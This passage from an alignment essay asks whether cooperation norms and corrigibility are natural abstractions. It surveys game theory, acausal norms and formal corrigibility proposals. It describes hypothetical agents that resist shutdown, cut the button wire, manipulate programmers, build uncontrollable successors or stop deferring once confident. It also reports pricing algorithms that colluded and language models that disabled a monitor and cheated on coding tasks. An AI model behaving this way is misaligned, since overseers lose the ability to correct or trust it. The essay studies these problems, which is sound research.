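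The largest difference between moral words and words like "gold" is in who can correct our use of them. Chemists can tell us that something we have always called gold is really another substance. In *Good on Twin Earth*, Geoffrey Sayre-McCord argues that we don't defer to scientists like this about what is good or just, and that we change our views as our moral theories change. He suggests that moral terms refer to kinds that matter normatively, which may not be the kinds that explain and predict events. Boyd sees less of a contrast, because he thinks moral inquiry is itself a study of human needs. A cook who discovered that lobsters feel pain could be persuaded that boiling them alive is cruel, but only if she already thought that their pain would matter.

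## Testing whether cooperation norms arise in any society of agents

Boyd's cluster of goods depends on what humans need, and Darwin's intelligent bees would need other things. Cooperation norms may not depend on the needs of any one species. These norms are rules of conduct, such as reciprocity or respect for possession, that a group of agents follows and enforces. Agents that meet repeatedly, whether people, bees or trading programs, have to decide whom to trust, who keeps what, and what to do about cheats. Curry and colleagues found approval of cooperation norms across 60 societies, but studied only humans. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, applies to agents in general.

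### Why meeting again matters

The standard model of cooperation is the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Defecting earns more points whatever the other player does, so two selfish players who meet once will both defect and get 1 point each instead of 3.

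Now suppose that after each round there is a probability δ (delta) that the players will meet again, and that each cooperates until the other defects and then defects forever. A player who keeps cooperating expects a total of 3/(1 − δ) points. A player who defects gets 5 points at once and 1 in every later round, so cooperating is at least as good if

3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ), which simplifies to δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5

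The calculation uses only the payoffs and the chance of meeting again, so it applies to any agents in this situation that can recognize one another, remember what happened and care about later rounds.

With milder retaliation, cooperation is stable only if the players are more likely to meet again. A player using "tit for tat" cooperates at first and then copies the other player's last move. An opponent who alternates between defecting and cooperating earns 5 and 0 in turn, which is better than always cooperating if δ is below 2/3. Repetition makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it, because permanent defection is stable at every value of δ. Anyone who cooperates alone among defectors gets 0 instead of 1.

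### Axelrod's tournaments and their lesson

Around 1980, the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited game theorists to submit programs that would play this game against one another for 200 rounds. Tit for tat, the simplest of the 14 entries, won. Axelrod published the results and held a second tournament with 62 entries, and tit for tat won again. In the second tournament, 14 of the top 15 programs were "nice", meaning that they were never the first to defect, compared with only one of the bottom 15. Axelrod advised players to be nice, retaliate promptly, forgive, and be easy to understand.

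A strategy's success depends on which other strategies it plays against. Axelrod found that a program that retaliated only after two defections in a row would have won his first tournament. When someone submitted it to the second, other programs exploited its tolerance of single defections, and it came 24th. In a 2004 rerun, a University of Southampton team entered 60 programs that recognized one another by their opening moves. Most of them then lowered their own scores to raise those of a few others, which took the top three places.

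Mistakes are a further problem for tit for tat. If two players use it and one defects by accident, the other copies the defection, the first copies that, and they take turns exploiting each other until someone makes another mistake. In a long match with rare mistakes, they spend equal time in each of the four outcomes and average (3 + 5 + 0 + 1)/4 = 2.25 points per round, the same as if they chose each move by tossing a coin. A more generous version forgives some defections at random. With these payoffs and a very long match, it can forgive up to one in three without making exploitation profitable.

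In 1993, Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund reported that another rule often beat tit for tat in simulations of evolving populations. A player using it repeats her last move after scoring 5 or 3 and switches after scoring 1 or 0. Two such players recover from a mistake after a single round of mutual defection. But someone who always defects against this rule alternates between scoring 5 and 1, averaging 3, the same as a partner who cooperates.

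William Press and Freeman Dyson found in 2012 that a player can even extort her opponent. One of their strategies ensures that whatever the extortioner earns above 1 point per round is three times what her opponent earns above 1 point. Her opponent does best by always cooperating, which earns him 1.91 points per round and the extortioner 3.73. Extortioners earn only 1 point each against one another, so they seldom take over a large population. The strategies that last all respond to what the other player did, but how soon they should retaliate and how much they should forgive depend on the opponents and on how often players make mistakes.

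### Many norms are stable

In this game, each player can guarantee herself at least 1 point per round by always defecting. Game theorists have proved that, roughly, any pattern of play that gives both players more than 1 point per round on average can be stable if the chance of meeting again is high enough. Results of this kind are called folk theorems.

Some of these patterns are very unequal. Suppose a lord alternates between defecting and cooperating, while his tenant always cooperates. If either departs from the pattern, both defect forever. The lord averages 4 points and the tenant 1.5, which is still more than the tenant would get from permanent conflict. The arrangement is stable if the chance of meeting again is at least about 0.85, by a calculation like the earlier one. The lord and tenant have a cooperation norm, and they might call a tenant who broke it disloyal.

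The AI researcher Andrew Critch (2022) concludes in *«Boundaries», Part 1* that the folk theorems give little basis for predicting what players will do or saying what they should do. An observer who had studied one society of agents could expect the next to punish departures from some pattern, but would not know which pattern. Having norms could therefore be a natural abstraction even if no particular norm is one.

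Rules about possession vary in the same way. The biologist John Maynard Smith showed that animals can avoid harmful fights if the owner of a territory always keeps it, or equally well if the newcomer always takes it. When the Mexican spider *Oecobius civitas* is driven from its hiding place, it may enter a neighbour's, and the neighbour usually leaves rather than fight. The newcomer's rule seems to be rare, perhaps because constant moving takes a lot of effort, so some stable norms are more likely than others.

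### What learning programs do

Experiments with programs that learn by trial and error can test whether cooperation appears without human biology. Jakob Foerster and colleagues (2018) trained pairs of programs on a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation earned −1 each and mutual defection −2. Programs that treated the other player as a fixed part of the environment averaged −1.98, which means they almost always defected. Programs that took into account how their moves would change what the other player learned averaged −1.06 and mostly played something close to tit for tat. Both kinds were able to cooperate, so the difference in their scores came from how they learned.

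The economist Emilio Calvano and colleagues (2020) had pricing algorithms compete in a simulated market. The algorithms couldn't communicate, and nobody programmed them to collude. Two of them typically gained 85% of the extra profit that a perfect cartel would make over ordinary competition. Three gained 64% and four gained 56%. When the experimenters forced one algorithm to cut its price, its rival cut prices too, and both then gradually returned to the high price. This norm of punishment and forgiveness benefited the algorithms at their customers' expense, so agents can learn to cooperate with each other without learning to treat outsiders well.

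Agents can also learn to enforce pointless rules. In a simulation by Raphael Köster and colleagues (2022), agents gathered berries, some of them poisonous, and received a reward for punishing anyone who broke a taboo. Groups learned to avoid the poisonous berries sooner if a harmless berry was also taboo, probably because the extra violations gave them more practice at enforcing taboos. The researchers chose the taboos, so the experiment tests how agents learn to enforce norms, not which norms they would invent.

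Ariel Flint Ashery and colleagues (2025) let groups of 24 to 200 copies of a language model develop a convention. The copies met in random pairs and scored points if both chose the same name from a list. Each remembered only its own recent meetings, yet whole groups settled on a single name. This is good evidence that a convention can spread without a leader, but weaker evidence about minds in general, because language models learn from human writing.

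### Boundaries between agents

Bargaining theorists try to predict which of many possible agreements people will reach. The mathematician John Nash proposed that people choose the division that maximizes the product of their gains over the "disagreement point", what each would get if talks failed. Suppose Ann and Ben can produce 10 units of grain by farming together. If they don't, Ben will get 4 units from his own plot and Ann will get nothing. Nash's solution gives Ann 3 units and Ben 7. If Ann could seize Ben's plot whenever talks failed, the solution would give her 7 and him 3.

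Critch points out that this solution works only if each side has somewhere safe to go when talks fail. He proposes that the boundaries of living systems, such as skins, fences, firewalls and national borders, provide that safety. To find the disagreement point, we would first look for a strong physical barrier. If there were none, we would look for a convention that protects the boundary, or ask whether the parties would have agreed to one before they knew their own positions. He calls these "research ideas" and does not prove that agents would adopt them.

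A strong wall protects its owner from any kind of agent that can't break it, but a convention against seizing Ben's plot is itself one of the many stable norms that the folk theorems allow. If Critch uses that convention to explain which norm people choose, he still has to explain why they adopted it.

### Norms among civilizations that never meet

Some writers extend the argument to civilizations that can never affect one another. They describe agreements between such civilizations as acausal, because each side would reach them only by reasoning about the other. Many stories about these agreements involve civilizations that simulate each other in detail. Critch's *Acausal normalcy* (2023) argues that short proofs would be more efficient. It cites Payor's lemma, a result in logic that starts from the condition

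☐(☐x → x) → x

where ☐ means "it is provable that". If the condition itself is provable, then x follows in six lines. Let x be "everyone follows the norm", and suppose that agents will all follow it once they can prove that a proof of x would make x true. The lemma then establishes x without an endless chain of agents reasoning about agents.

Critch also suggests thinking about norms rather than bargains with one distant civilization, because many civilizations could reward the same conduct. But he mostly assumes that the norms would protect boundaries. He says that "You should get my consent before entering my home" seems more important than a rule about copying each season's fashions because the first concerns a boundary, but he leaves the argument for later. He doesn't expect AI systems to discover and obey such norms automatically.

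A reviewer of *Acausal normalcy* also doubted the logical model, because searching for proofs is impractical and nobody knows how to extend the result far beyond simple programs playing the prisoner's dilemma. The reviewer added that unknown conditions elsewhere could make most civilizations hate logarithmic spirals, which would create a norm against them that no human had thought of.

Critch's *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal* (2026) relies on focal points instead of proofs. For example, two people who must meet in Paris but can't communicate will probably both go to the Eiffel Tower at noon. Critch imagines asking members of a vast range of civilizations whether stealing is good or bad, when they all know that everyone is trying to give the most common answer. He argues that any civilization needs stable expectations about who controls what, that one that openly approved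 of stealing is hard to imagine, and that most respondents would notice this and answer "bad". Critch stipulates both the shared knowledge and the choice between two answers. He accepts that a civilization could recognize the common answer without endorsing or obeying it.

Under the essay's definition, an act is stealing only if it violates expectations about who controls something. So the spider that takes over a neighbour's hiding place isn't stealing if both spiders expect the neighbour to leave. This makes "stealing is bad" compatible with very different systems of property, perhaps even the lord's.

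A commenter on *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal* objected that the question about stealing combines stealing from one's own group with stealing from outsiders. If we asked about each separately, the common answers might be that stealing from one's own group is bad and stealing from outsiders is good. The essay responds to a similar worry by arguing that civilizations also form larger societies, which need norms against conquest. That is plausible for civilizations that trade, but civilizations that never meet have no trade or peace between them to protect.

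In *AI creation and the cosmic host*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom thinks humanity probably exists within a "cosmic host", meaning the entities whose preferences and agreements dominate at the largest scale, and suggests that we should be humble towards it. *What can we say about the cosmic host* identifies three ways the host's norms might form (contact, bargaining over influence and acausal coordination), which would produce different kinds of norms. It concludes that Bostrom's assumptions about the motives and reasoning of aliens and advanced AI systems need better support.

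### Does cooperation produce kindness?

Agents could follow cooperation norms without being kind. Soares (2022), in *Niceness is unnatural*, argues that kindness helped our ancestors reproduce, presumably by helping them form alliances, but that other traits might have worked too, such as a reputation for honesty or a mind that potential allies could inspect. Kindness can also vary in how far to adopt another's aims, how long to be patient and which kinds of cheating to notice. The tournaments support this, because the best amount of forgiveness depends on the other players and on the error rate.

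Soares also thinks human empathy may depend on how our brains work. People may represent others' minds with the same machinery they use to represent their own, so imagining someone's pain is painful. An AI system with a different design might not develop empathy from the same training. Even a kind system could change as it reflected on its aims. If it was kind to people in front of its camera but not to distant ones, it could resolve the inconsistency by extending its kindness to everyone or by abandoning it.

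In the discussion of *Niceness is unnatural*, a commenter who had reviewed much of the work on shard theory agreed that kindness won't appear by default, but thought developers could study how human kindness works and build something similar without repeating evolution. The commenter added that an agent that already valued altruism and approved of valuing it would try to avoid changes it expected to remove that value. Another commenter preferred "contingent" to "unnatural", because kindness occurs often and reliably in nature.

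In the same discussion, Wentworth guesses that niceness is more likely to be a natural abstraction than human values as a whole. This doesn't contradict Soares, who is mostly predicting what AI systems will want rather than which concepts they will have. Wentworth considers the question empirical and hopes researchers can answer it before anyone builds an AI system far more capable than people.

Whether competition would produce recognizable values also depends on how loosely we describe them. In an online discussion of affection, play and anger, one commenter accepted that such drives help stabilize cooperation but doubted that an AI system would need a recognizable version of any of them. Another comment described affection as a spectrum, ranging from merely associating certain peers with good things, such as food, to seeking out their company, grooming them and trying to further their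 interests. Competition is much more likely to produce the simple association repeatedly, but the fuller form is closer to what people mean by friendship.

### When nobody can retaliate

The argument from repeated games also assumes that a victim can make defection costly. In the original game, a cheat's score falls from 3 points per round to 1. Suppose instead that a stronger player still gets p points per round after the other stops cooperating. Permanent retaliation then deters her only if

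δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − p)

If p is 2, the chance of meeting again must be at least 0.67 to deter her from cheating. If p is 2.5, it must be at least 0.8. If p is 3 or more, she loses nothing in later rounds by cheating, so no chance of meeting again is high enough to deter her.

In 1751, David Hume imagined rational creatures living among us who were too weak to resist us or make us feel their resentment. He thought we would be bound by humanity to treat them gently, but not by justice, because justice depends on a rough equality of power. The reviewer of *Acausal normalcy* raised a similar problem for norms between civilizations, since agents that have less to fear from others have less reason to be nice to them. The reviewer added that advanced agents might not count humans as relevant, or might treat us as defectors because of how we treat animals.

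A strong agent might still fear a coalition of weaker ones, or a stronger agent that could later learn how it had behaved. Carlsmith accepts that the practical benefits of tolerance often depend on comparable power, but thinks humans and AI systems may have comparable power at crucial stages of AI development. These are good reasons for restraint while an agent is uncertain, but they would no longer apply if it became confident that nobody could find out what it had done or respond.

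### Following a norm and valuing it

Carlsmith thinks being nice involves giving other agents' preferences some weight for their own sake. He imagines people who mainly want to make paperclips but who obey the law and deal honestly with their neighbours. He thinks a tolerant society should leave them alone, even though their hobby seems pointless. He doesn't claim that many kinds of agent would converge on this ethic.

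In a 2025 talk, Carlsmith asked whether agents with good values can compete with agents that care only about power. One hopeful answer is the "strategy-stealing assumption" that agents with good values can copy whatever works for their rivals. A utilitarian and an agent that wants only paperclips could gather resources in the same way and differ only in how they eventually used them. If both kept their agreements, an observer could conclude that they were reliable partners but couldn't tell which one cared about others.

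Carlsmith thinks the assumption may well be false. He imagines agents that, like locusts, want only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. Such an agent might burn up a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1% sooner. The utilitarian and the paperclip maker would both regret that waste and could agree to avoid it, but the locust wants to consume resources, so it has no reason to agree. Good agents might also be at a disadvantage because they refuse to lie or have to protect frail humans. Carlsmith is unsure how bleak a world of locusts would be. They would need to be intelligent enough to build spaceships, and they might be conscious and find some cooperation useful, though agents that cooperate only because it is useful have little reason to be kind to the weak.

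*Acausal normalcy* notes that agents can come to value norms they first followed for advantage. To test whether this has happened, an experimenter can lower the chance of meeting again until selfish players would defect. Kenneth Payne and Baptiste Alloui-Cros did this in 2025 with language models playing the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In one tournament, each round had a 75% chance of being the last, so the chance of another round (δ) was 0.25, well below the 0.5 selfish players need to sustain cooperation. Google's model cooperated about 2% of the time and OpenAI's about 96%. OpenAI's model was evidently not calculating its own advantage, but it may have been repeating a habit from training rather than showing concern for the other player.

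## Testing whether corrigibility is one simple concept

Cooperation norms weaken when one agent has nothing to fear from the others. Corrigibility is meant to hold even then, because a corrigible agent lets its principal correct, change or shut it down whether or not the principal could force it to.

If everything we expect of a corrigible agent follows from one simple idea, corrigibility may be a natural abstraction. Whether a capable agent that pursues goals would stay corrigible is a separate question, and researchers who doubt it call corrigibility "anti-natural". Corrigibility could be both a natural abstraction and anti-natural, just as a vow of silence is easy to understand but hard to keep.

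### What a corrigible agent does

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues introduced the term into AI research in *Corrigibility* (2015). They expect a corrigible agent to do at least four things. It tolerates, and preferably helps with, its programmers' attempts to alter it or switch it off. It doesn't manipulate or deceive them. It repairs safety measures, such as a shutdown button, if they break, or reports the fault. It preserves the programmers' control when it modifies itself or creates other agents.

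Most goals give an agent reasons to resist correction. An agent that wants to make paperclips expects fewer paperclips if its programmers give it another goal, so it has a reason to stop them or to hide that its goal is wrong. To study this mathematically, Soares and colleagues consider only a shutdown button and set five requirements, which they call desiderata.

1. The agent shuts down if someone presses the button.
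2. It has no incentive to prevent anyone from pressing the button.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or cause someone else to press it.
4. It creates other agents only if they obey shutdown commands too.
5. Otherwise, it pursues its ordinary goal.

An agent can meet some of these requirements without the others. Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, imagines "Sleepy-Bot", an AI that wants only to switch itself off. It would never resist shutdown, but it would press its own shutdown button as soon as it could. An agent could also shut down whenever its button was pressed, while handing all its work to programs that have no button. If one idea lies behind the list, it has to explain why we want all these behaviours together.

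### Making the agent indifferent

A simple approach is to reward the agent for its work if nobody presses the button, and for shutting down if somebody does. Suppose the agent gets 10 points for the work and 2 for shutting down, and there is a 50% chance that someone will press the button. The agent expects 6 points. If it can cut the button's wire and lose only 1 point by doing so, it expects 9, so it cuts the wire. Raising the reward for shutdown to 20 creates the opposite problem. The agent then expects 15 points if it waits, but 19 if it can frighten its programmers into pressing the button and lose only 1 point by doing so.

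Utility indifference, a technique that Stuart Armstrong devised, adjusts the shutdown reward so that both outcomes are worth the same. It adds

correction = E(work | not pressed) − E(shutdown | pressed)

where E is the number of points the agent expects, given the action it is considering. In the example the correction is 10 − 2 = 8, which makes shutdown worth 10. Cutting the wire would now leave the agent with 9 points instead of 10. Soares and colleagues prove that such an agent shuts down when someone presses the button, and that it won't sacrifice any of the value of its work to change the chance of that happening.

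But the agent has no reason to make its successors obey. Suppose it is writing software for construction machinery, and including a stop command would reduce the value of its work from 10 points to 9.99. Without the command, the machines would keep running after a shutdown, which scores −1,000. The correction then becomes 10 − (−1,000) = 1,010, which brings the total back to 10. The agent therefore leaves out the stop command, however much damage the machines might cause.

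The agent also has a strange incentive to get its button pressed after bad news. Suppose it will get 10 points if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If it only watches, it expects 5. It could instead build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. Because the agent plans as if the button will never be pressed, it would then treat tails as ruled out and expect 10. An agent that couldn't reach its own button might do something destructive after bad luck so that its programmers would press it.

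Indifference to the shutdown button was a reasonable candidate for the idea behind the list, since one equation expresses it. The construction example rules it out, because an agent that doesn't care whether its button works has no reason to give its successors one. Soares and colleagues also reject using separate penalties for deception, blocking the button and so on. An agent that still gains from misleading its programmers would have a reason to search for methods that the penalties don't cover.

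### Deference from uncertainty

An agent might instead accept shutdown because it isn't sure what its human principal wants. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) modelled this as the off-switch game. The agent can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the human veto it. Suppose the action has a 60% chance of being worth +10 to the human and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, and switching off is worth 0. If the human knows which it is, she will allow the action if it's good and veto it if it's bad, so deferring to her is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

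The agent gains less by deferring as it becomes more certain. If p is its probability that the action is good, acting is worth 20p − 10 and deferring is worth 10p, so deferring gains it 10(1 − p). That is 4 points when p is 0.6, half a point when p is 0.95 and nothing when p is 1. If the human makes the wrong decision at a rate e, deferring is worth only 10(p − e), and it beats acting only if

e < 1 − p

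In other words, the agent should accept a veto only while the human is less likely than the agent to be wrong. An agent that is 95% sure it is right would ignore a veto from a human who errs 10% of the time.

An agent that is uncertain about its goal can study people until it has learned everything it can, and then it has no reason to defer to them. Yudkowsky and others call this the problem of fully updated deference. If the agent foresees this, it may resist shutdown now so that it can act on what it learns later. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes an AI that tries to serve human preferences but plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humans' favourite colour. It is unsure only about the colour, so it has a reason to ask people which colour they like, but none to listen when they say they don't want paperclips.

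Defenders of the approach reply that an agent that had correctly learned what people want could safely stop deferring. That is true, but someone would still have to write a learning procedure that reaches the right answer, and researchers wanted corrigibility partly to protect against mistakes in that procedure. In the discussion of *Simplifying Corrigibility*, an essay that tries to reduce corrigibility to its hardest part, a commenter compared value learning to science, which makes progress even before anyone has thought of the true theory. The reply was that an agent with an approximately correct goal would resist further improvements to it. Accepting a new goal would mean giving up what it currently wants, whereas a scientist can replace a theory and still want to know the truth.

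The game shows that a veto is valuable when the person who holds it knows more than the agent, and any capable agent could learn this. But this explains corrigibility only while the agent believes its principal is better informed. Developers most need an agent to accept correction when it is confident and mistaken.

### One idea behind the list

Arbital's *Hard problem of corrigibility*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of alignment, sets out Yudkowsky's conjecture that corrigibility has a relatively simple core that doesn't depend on the details of human values. On this view, aliens who wanted to build a corrigible AI would arrive at the same core, and so would an AI building another AI. This is very close to the claim that corrigibility is a natural abstraction.

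The entry's candidate for the core is that the agent should reason as if an outside force were still building it, might have made mistakes in its design, and could correct them by watching and intervening, provided the agent didn't manipulate or dismantle that force. Much of the list follows from this. An unfinished agent should accept changes, since they may fix a fault it can't see. It should be honest, because its builders can't find faults that it hides. It should repair a broken button so that they can still intervene, and it shouldn't create a successor that has its faults but that they can't correct. It should also ask before doing anything drastic, since its own calculations may be wrong.

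The kind of uncertainty in the off-switch game would not be enough for the core of corrigibility. An agent with a formula for learning its goal from its programmers might conclude that the best plan is to take them apart, molecule by molecule, to learn everything about them. The core requires the agent to treat the formula itself as possibly wrong, and nobody has found a satisfactory way to express this mathematically.

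We can test the conjecture with the conditions for a natural latent. Suppose an apprentice electrician welcomes inspections, reports blown fuses and admits which wires she is unsure about. If she does all this because she knows she is still learning, we can divide her conduct into batches, infer that attitude from any large batch and use it to predict the others. Suppose another apprentice follows the same rules because his employer pays a bonus for each. We may then be able to predict little about how well he follows one rule from how well he follows another. Corrigibility could therefore be a natural latent over agents that see themselves as unfinished, but not over agents that developers have trained to follow separate rules.

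Defining "manipulate" is another difficulty. A doctor who shows a smoker a photograph of a diseased lung is trying to change his mind partly through fear, and people disagree about whether that is manipulation. If aliens drew the line elsewhere, they would have a different idea of corrigibility. A definition that depends less on local standards might count influence as manipulative if it would persuade the principal to leave the agent alone whether or not the agent had a fault. That would cover most of what matters for correction, though it wouldn't settle every disputed case.

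Wentworth and Lorell approached the question in 2025 through instrumental goals, which an agent pursues only because they serve a larger plan. Someone who wants cocoa for a chocolate cake leaves enough money for eggs, keeps the oven accessible and stops shopping for cocoa if he decides to make a lemon cake instead. If he wanted cocoa for its own sake, he might spend all his money on it and fill the kitchen with sacks. They suggest that an agent that treated every goal as instrumental might be corrigible, and that developers might be able to build one with no final goal above the rest.

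This is the best reason to expect many minds to share the concept. Every capable planner divides its work into parts, and those parts must not interfere with one another or continue after the plan changes. But a part normally yields because doing so helps the overall plan. An agent that had formed its own view of the plan could conclude that ignoring an order to stop would help the plan more.

### Whether partial corrigibility repairs itself

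Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, argued that developers don't have to get corrigibility exactly right because it has a broad "basin of attraction". *A broad basin of attraction around human values?* quotes his reasoning that an agent usually prefers to build successors that share its own preferences, so any distortion in its version of its overseer's preferences will persist. A corrigible agent instead prefers to build successors that share the overseer's actual preferences, even if it doesn't yet share them perfectly. Christiano thinks an agent needs only a rough understanding of people to know that its overseer wants it to stop when she presses the off button, or that she doesn't want it to lie to her.

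If he is right, corrigibility resembles one of Boyd's clusters, whose properties support one another. An honest agent will report that its shutdown button is broken, and if it is also willing to be changed, an engineer can fix the fault. But some faults would prevent their own repair, since an agent that has learned to hide its mistakes will probably also hide the fact that it does so.

In 2024, Harms proposed that developers give an AI corrigibility as its only goal, and the basin is central to his argument. He pictures all possible goals as a map. Most of the map is flat, because an agent that is 60% interested in paperclips and 40% interested in staples has no reason to eliminate either interest. He places human values at a tiny spot on a flat area, so an AI that narrowly misses them has no reason to move closer. He considers corrigibility a larger target because it is simpler, and he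 thinks the ground around it slopes inwards because a mostly corrigible agent will help its principal make it fully corrigible.

In an interview with Robert Wiblin, Harms says that the AI should have no views about how the world ought to be. He expects any such preferences, even good ones, to become distorted as the AI repeatedly improves itself. The agent he proposes would bring a cup of coffee after checking that it wouldn't burn anyone. If its principal told it to build a biological weapon, it would check repeatedly that she understood the consequences and then build it. Harms considers this danger of misuse the proposal's greatest flaw.

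Jeremy Gillen's *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* describes the basin as an abstract picture of ordinary engineering. Engineers test a design, find problems, work out their causes and devise fixes. A corrigible agent doesn't interfere with this process, but the engineers may still fail to notice or understand a problem. A commenter elsewhere compared the basin to a space probe that accepts new software by radio. Engineers can correct almost anything in the probe from Earth, but if an update accidentally breaks the receiver, the probe can't receive any more corrections.

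The basin depends on engineers introducing few new faults as they correct old ones. If each round of corrections removes half of an agent's faults and introduces two new ones, the number of faults settles at four. If each round is a major redesign that still removes half but introduces 20, the number settles at 40. After conversations with Gillen and others, Harms has since raised a similar concern, that a change that looks small when described as "slightly more corrigible" may require an almost entirely new mind, which could land outside the basin. He has also said that the formal definition he proposed would give an agent reasons to stop being corrigible and take over the Earth.

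An agent might also reason its way out of corrigibility. In another commenter's story, an AI wants to help its supervisor but also cares about a second person. It realizes that these wants could conflict and decides to help the supervisor unless he someday tries to hurt the other person. The AI is then no longer corrigible, even though its decision seems harmless and even admirable. The commenter warned that this is only a made-up story about an AI with human-like motives, and thought the same of the argument for a broad basin.

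### Why a capable agent might not stay corrigible

Yudkowsky thinks corrigibility probably has a simpler core than human values, but he expects it to be very hard to produce by training on human-labelled examples. In his view, almost any detailed way of thinking leads to not deferring. He points out that humans didn't end up deferring to natural selection, even though it produced them. He also argues that people taught from childhood to respect baby-eating aliens wouldn't defer to them for long, because the more they thought about their own values, the less reason they would see to defer.

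Yudkowsky expects Christiano to reply that a human who really wanted to be corrigible to aliens could be, and that training might produce an AI with that desire. Yudkowsky's comparison is weaker against this reply because natural selection wasn't aimed at making humans obedient, whereas developers could reward deference directly. However, an agent might learn to defer only when doing so brought a reward.

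*Simplifying Corrigibility* defines "anti-natural" more precisely, as describing a property that a ranking of end states can't straightforwardly express. An agent that ranks finishing its work above being switched off has a reason to prevent shutdown. If it ranks being switched off higher, it has a reason to cause shutdown. If it ranks them equally, any change in its prospects can lead it to favor one over the other.

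According to the essay, not resisting shutdown or modification is the only anti-natural part of corrigibility, and it alone should define the concept. Once the shutdown button exists, obeying it follows from not resisting it. The ban on causing shutdown may be too strict, because an agent that finds a serious fault in itself should perhaps ask someone to switch it off. The requirement to pursue an ordinary goal only establishes that there is a goal to correct.

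The essay's most controversial claim is that a corrigible AI needn't build corrigible successors. Creating an uncontrollable AI would be disastrous, but so would starting a nuclear war or steering an asteroid into the Earth, and nobody calls those failures of corrigibility. A general preference for reversible, low-impact outcomes would rule out all three. If this is right, the usual list of requirements for corrigibility combines one unusual property with several ordinary safety goals, and a learner would have the most trouble acquiring the unusual property.

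In the discussion, the author says that a preference for low impact would also rule out manipulation, because manipulating the programmers would have drastic and permanent effects. This is less convincing, because although an attempt to seize power would have such effects, a quiet lie that persuades an engineer to leave a minor fault alone might not. A commenter asked how anyone could tell from the physical state of the universe in 100 years whether an AI had manipulated him in 2032. The author replied that the tools for keeping an AI's actions low-impact and reversible don't exist yet, but that if researchers developed them, they could prevent manipulation in the short term while working on turning a corrigible AI into a fully aligned one.

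Another commenter suggested that following instructions could replace corrigibility, since a developer could tell the agent not to manipulate anyone. But an agent can follow instructions in many ways. If it gives earlier instructions priority over later ones, telling it to change that rule won't work. If it wants to follow as many instructions as possible, it may try to get people to give it trillions of easy ones.

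### Two recent formal proposals

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2026) builds corrigibility from five separate scores. From most to least important, they reward the agent for waiting for human approval, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing its task. The agent adds up the weighted scores, and the weights are far enough apart that success at the task can't make up for breaking a safety rule. For example, suppose the task adds between −1 and 1 point to the total. Breaking the rule against irreversible effects can then gain the agent at most 2 points on the task. If every violation lowers that rule's score by at least half a point before weighting, the rule needs a weight of more than 4.

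Nayebi motivates this design by proving that no single reward can meet all five desiderata in a certain class of environments. In these environments, the agent can permanently set its reward to more than twice the highest value it could normally get, and it gets positive rewards even in states people consider catastrophic. This is weak evidence that corrigibility has several parts, because the design also adds its five scores into one number. The proof mainly shows what goes wrong when an agent can overwrite its reward and the reward ignores catastrophes.

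For a single decision, Nayebi proves that the best policy is always to wait for approval, leave the switch working and tell the truth. This holds even in the versions of the off-switch game where Andrew Garber and colleagues found that giving the human more information can make an ordinary agent less willing to wait. The agent also benefits the human on average, provided that she switches it off whenever she expects its action to be worse than shutdown, and that an immediate shutdown would do no harm on average. Without such assumptions, being corrigible doesn't guarantee that an agent is beneficial, or the reverse.

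The guarantee for many decisions in a row covers only agents that care very little about the future. Let γ be the value of the next round relative to the current one, and let W be the sum of the weights on the four safety scores plus the most the task can contribute. Nayebi requires each safety margin to exceed 2Wγ/(1 − γ). One of those margins is smaller than the weight on avoiding irreversible effects, which is less than a quarter of W because the other three safety weights are larger. So γ/(1 − γ) must be below 1/8, and γ must be below 1/9. An agent with a higher γ might find it worthwhile to break a rule now for future rewards.

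*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025), accepted at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, modifies how an agent with almost any goal scores its actions. The agent gains the ability to refuse updates (new goals or shutdowns) without penalty. It then scores each action by the value that action would have had under the original goal if the agent had refused all updates, plus a small bonus for accepting them.

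Suppose a robot in a maze can earn 10 points by going straight to a target, but has to pass a square where it may receive a shutdown signal. It can also take a detour to press a button that disables the signal, but then it earns only 8. If it goes straight and accepts signals, it will be shut down half the time and earn 5 points on average. With a bonus of 0.1, the scores are as follows.

| What the robot does | Original score | Transformed score |
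|---|---|---|
| Goes straight there, refuses signals | 10 | 10 |
| Goes straight there, accepts signals | 5 | 10.1 |
| Disables the signal first, refuses signals | 8 | 8 |
| Disables the signal first, accepts signals | 8 | 8.1 |

The robot now goes straight to the target and accepts any signal. It gets its score when it chooses an action, before the action takes effect, so being shut down afterwards doesn't lower that score. It can still make long-term plans, because the score is a prediction of long-term results under the original goal.

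Hudson proves that the transformed goal is corrigible and performs as well as the original until someone requests an update. The original goal must not include preserving itself, and the proof about performance assumes that an action has the same results whichever goal the agent has. Blocking an update must also leave the agent at least slightly worse off, because otherwise it has no reason not to block one. Hudson also adds a penalty for actions that create incorrigible successors, and assumes that developers can identify those actions.

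The table compares how the three approaches produce each behaviour.

| Behaviour | Utility indifference | Nayebi | Hudson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuts down when told | Correction term | Score for waiting for approval | Transformation |
| Doesn't prevent shutdown | Correction term, with exceptions | Score for keeping the switch working | Transformation |
| Doesn't cause shutdown | Correction term, with exceptions | Scores for waiting, truth and reversibility | Transformation |
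| Creates only corrigible successors | Fails | Successors inherit all five scores | Added penalty |
| Doesn't lie | Not covered | Score for truthfulness | Only removes the incentive to lie to avoid updates |
| Otherwise pursues its goal | Yes | Lowest-ranked score | Transformation |

Nayebi combines several concepts and ranks them. Hudson comes closer to finding a single concept, but it is narrower than what Yudkowsky had in mind. An agent that accepts every update might still do serious damage before anyone asked it to stop. In one test, language models were given coding tasks that were impossible to solve honestly. When prompted with a transformed goal, they disabled a monitor 1% of the time instead of 73%, but they still cheated about 92% of the time.

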